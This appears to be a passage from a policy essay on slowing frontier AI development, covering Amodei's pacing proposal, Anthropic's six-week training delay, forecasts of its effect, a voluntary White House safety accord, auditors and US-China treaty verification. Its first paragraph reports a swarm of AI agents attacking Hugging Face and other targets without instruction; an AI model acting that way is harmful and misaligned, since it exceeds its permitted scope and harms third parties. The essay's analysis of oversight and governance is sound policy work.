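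In September, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would coordinate limits on AI progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that parts of the second face legal obstacles and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

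On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called the delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

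The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modeled how long the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, because the wait recurs with each model, whereas a late start to one training run happens once. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period. If companies kept to it throughout the fastest phase of AI progress, he estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require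 would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and they assume the rule covers even small improvements.

OpenAI also held back a model, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a month before its planned release, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, the new model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. OpenAI was therefore still close to the lead two months after it shelved the earlier model.

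Neither company got the 0 that the model assigns to a country that pauses alone. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. So companies can delay for a few weeks despite competition. But Lifland's estimate implies that such delays achieve very little, and these cases don't show whether a company could withstand a delay long enough to matter.

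### Who can check a pause?

As Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. The strongest evidence that the delay is real is the company's share prospectus of 26 October, which mentions a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay weeks before Amodei presented it as an example to others.

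Embedded evaluators could eventually close this gap. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which Anthropic has promised six members of METR employee-like access, but this depends on the company's own policy. When four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast it was developing AI, the company redacted the most important evidence from their report because competitors could have used it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also finds that the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, to protect their intellectual property. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same problem, which here arises between companies.

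### Six signatures in Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a chance for rival companies to adopt a common standard for such checks. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement. Each company is to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, set up an internal team to make sure its internal controls work, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of its board is to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

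Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it contains no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. It also does not commit anyone to slow down. In the model, auditors might raise p, but a higher p has no effect without a penalty. Publishing bad audit findings could still drive away a company's customers or prompt Congress to act, and the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

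The accord does at least have dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for monitoring alignment by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

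The American government can also punish a company without the accord, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it has no such power over a laboratory in China.

### Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, saw the plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of the governance of AI.

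China's suspicion is understandable. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. An agreement that froze AI at present levels would also leave American companies ahead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left five states with the bomb. Most countries accepted that inequality because they gained protection or civilian technology in return. It isn't clear what the United States would offer China.

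Beijing has not rejected international rules for AI and wants to help write them. According to Semafor's *View*, its foreign minister said in early summer that China was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. In September, China and the United States also took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes this but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a small step can come before a larger one, though it does not make the larger one likely.

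ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether China would keep developing AI at the same speed if America slowed down. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind America, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Chinese laboratories save effort by training models on the outputs of American ones and by copying methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who gets less help when the leader slows down.

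ChinaTalk also argues that American companies could give up much of their computing power and lose less ground than people expect. Ho and colleagues' formula from the last section makes this plausible. With k at 0.168, halving the computation used for training lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points. The best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, so the loss would equal roughly two and a half months of progress. But this calculation covers only training, and companies also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

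ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without an agreement with China. Lifland disagrees, mainly because he thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and he expects reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The American lead is far shorter than that on either of ChinaTalk's estimates, so the United States could slow down for a few months alone but would need China's agreement to do so for several years.

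### Treaties on paper

Several groups have described what an agreement with China might contain. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", published in July 2026, calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) explains that companies in several countries would build more capable AI slowly and be transparent about everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would remove most of the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because only the weights would stay secret. The companies with the best methods would lose the most by revealing them, and at present those companies are American.

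Semafor's columnist found the plan more optimistic about economic growth than its reputation suggests, but compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. That is a fair comment on the plan's chances of being adopted, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail if governments signed it. The same objection would have applied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

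Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. In an assurance game, the pause could change what the rival expects and so bring about a joint pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would give the rival a head start, which is why Lifland needs the fallback of resuming research.

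Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction. The treaty would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used for training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Because better algorithms would soon make these limits ineffective, the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

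Inspectors could count chips much as they count uranium, but the ban on research has the same weakness as the germ treaty, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without a building that inspectors could find. They would still need many chips to test it at full scale. The AI treaty would therefore work better the more computing power a dangerous model needs. That requirement may be lower than regulators assumed, since Anthropic has disclosed that some leading models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

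Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei, that blog posts are nice but laws are better. An American ban would bind American companies but give no assurance about companies elsewhere, so it is open to Amodei's objection about authoritarian states.

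Mowshowitz thinks Amodei should first say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei argues against pausing because of the benefits of AI, because he believes companies can build it safely, and because he fears authoritarian states. Only the last reason depends on what rivals do. If the first two are enough for him to reject even a joint pause, then both sides pausing is not worth 3 in his ranking, and better inspectors would not change his mind.

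Fist and Khan recommend that the government prepare to slow down before deciding whether to do so, by taking steps now that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated. This suits a government that is unsure which game it is in, because inspection methods take years to develop and the government does not have to use them.

### How to find out

The United States and China could measure the probability of detection before signing a treaty. Each could hide several large training runs among the ordinary work of its own data centres and invite the other's inspectors to find them with instruments that both had approved. The two governments would then publish how many runs the inspectors found and how often they raised a false alarm. If the inspectors found 9 out of 10 and raised a false alarm in 1 case out of 10, the difference of 0.8 would be well above the 0.5 that the example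 requires. If they found 4 out of 10, a treaty would need a much heavier penalty or better instruments. The two governments might refuse to hold such a trial, which would suggest that the obstacle is political and that better inspection technology alone would not remove it.

ChinaTalk's claim about the slipstream is also testable, though a six-week delay is too short to show anything. If American companies held back new models for at least six months, forecasters could compare how quickly Chinese models improved before and after. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese progress should slow noticeably. If instead the gap closed by a month for every month of delay, Amodei's fear of pausing alone would be justified.

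The accord will provide a smaller test. From January 2027, an outside auditor could conclude that a profitable model is unsafe while a competitor is about to release its own. If the company held the model back for months and published the reason, and its competitors did the same when auditors found their models unsafe, that would be good evidence that rivals can restrain themselves. If auditors never reported a serious problem, outsiders would need to know who had chosen the auditors before taking this as reassurance.
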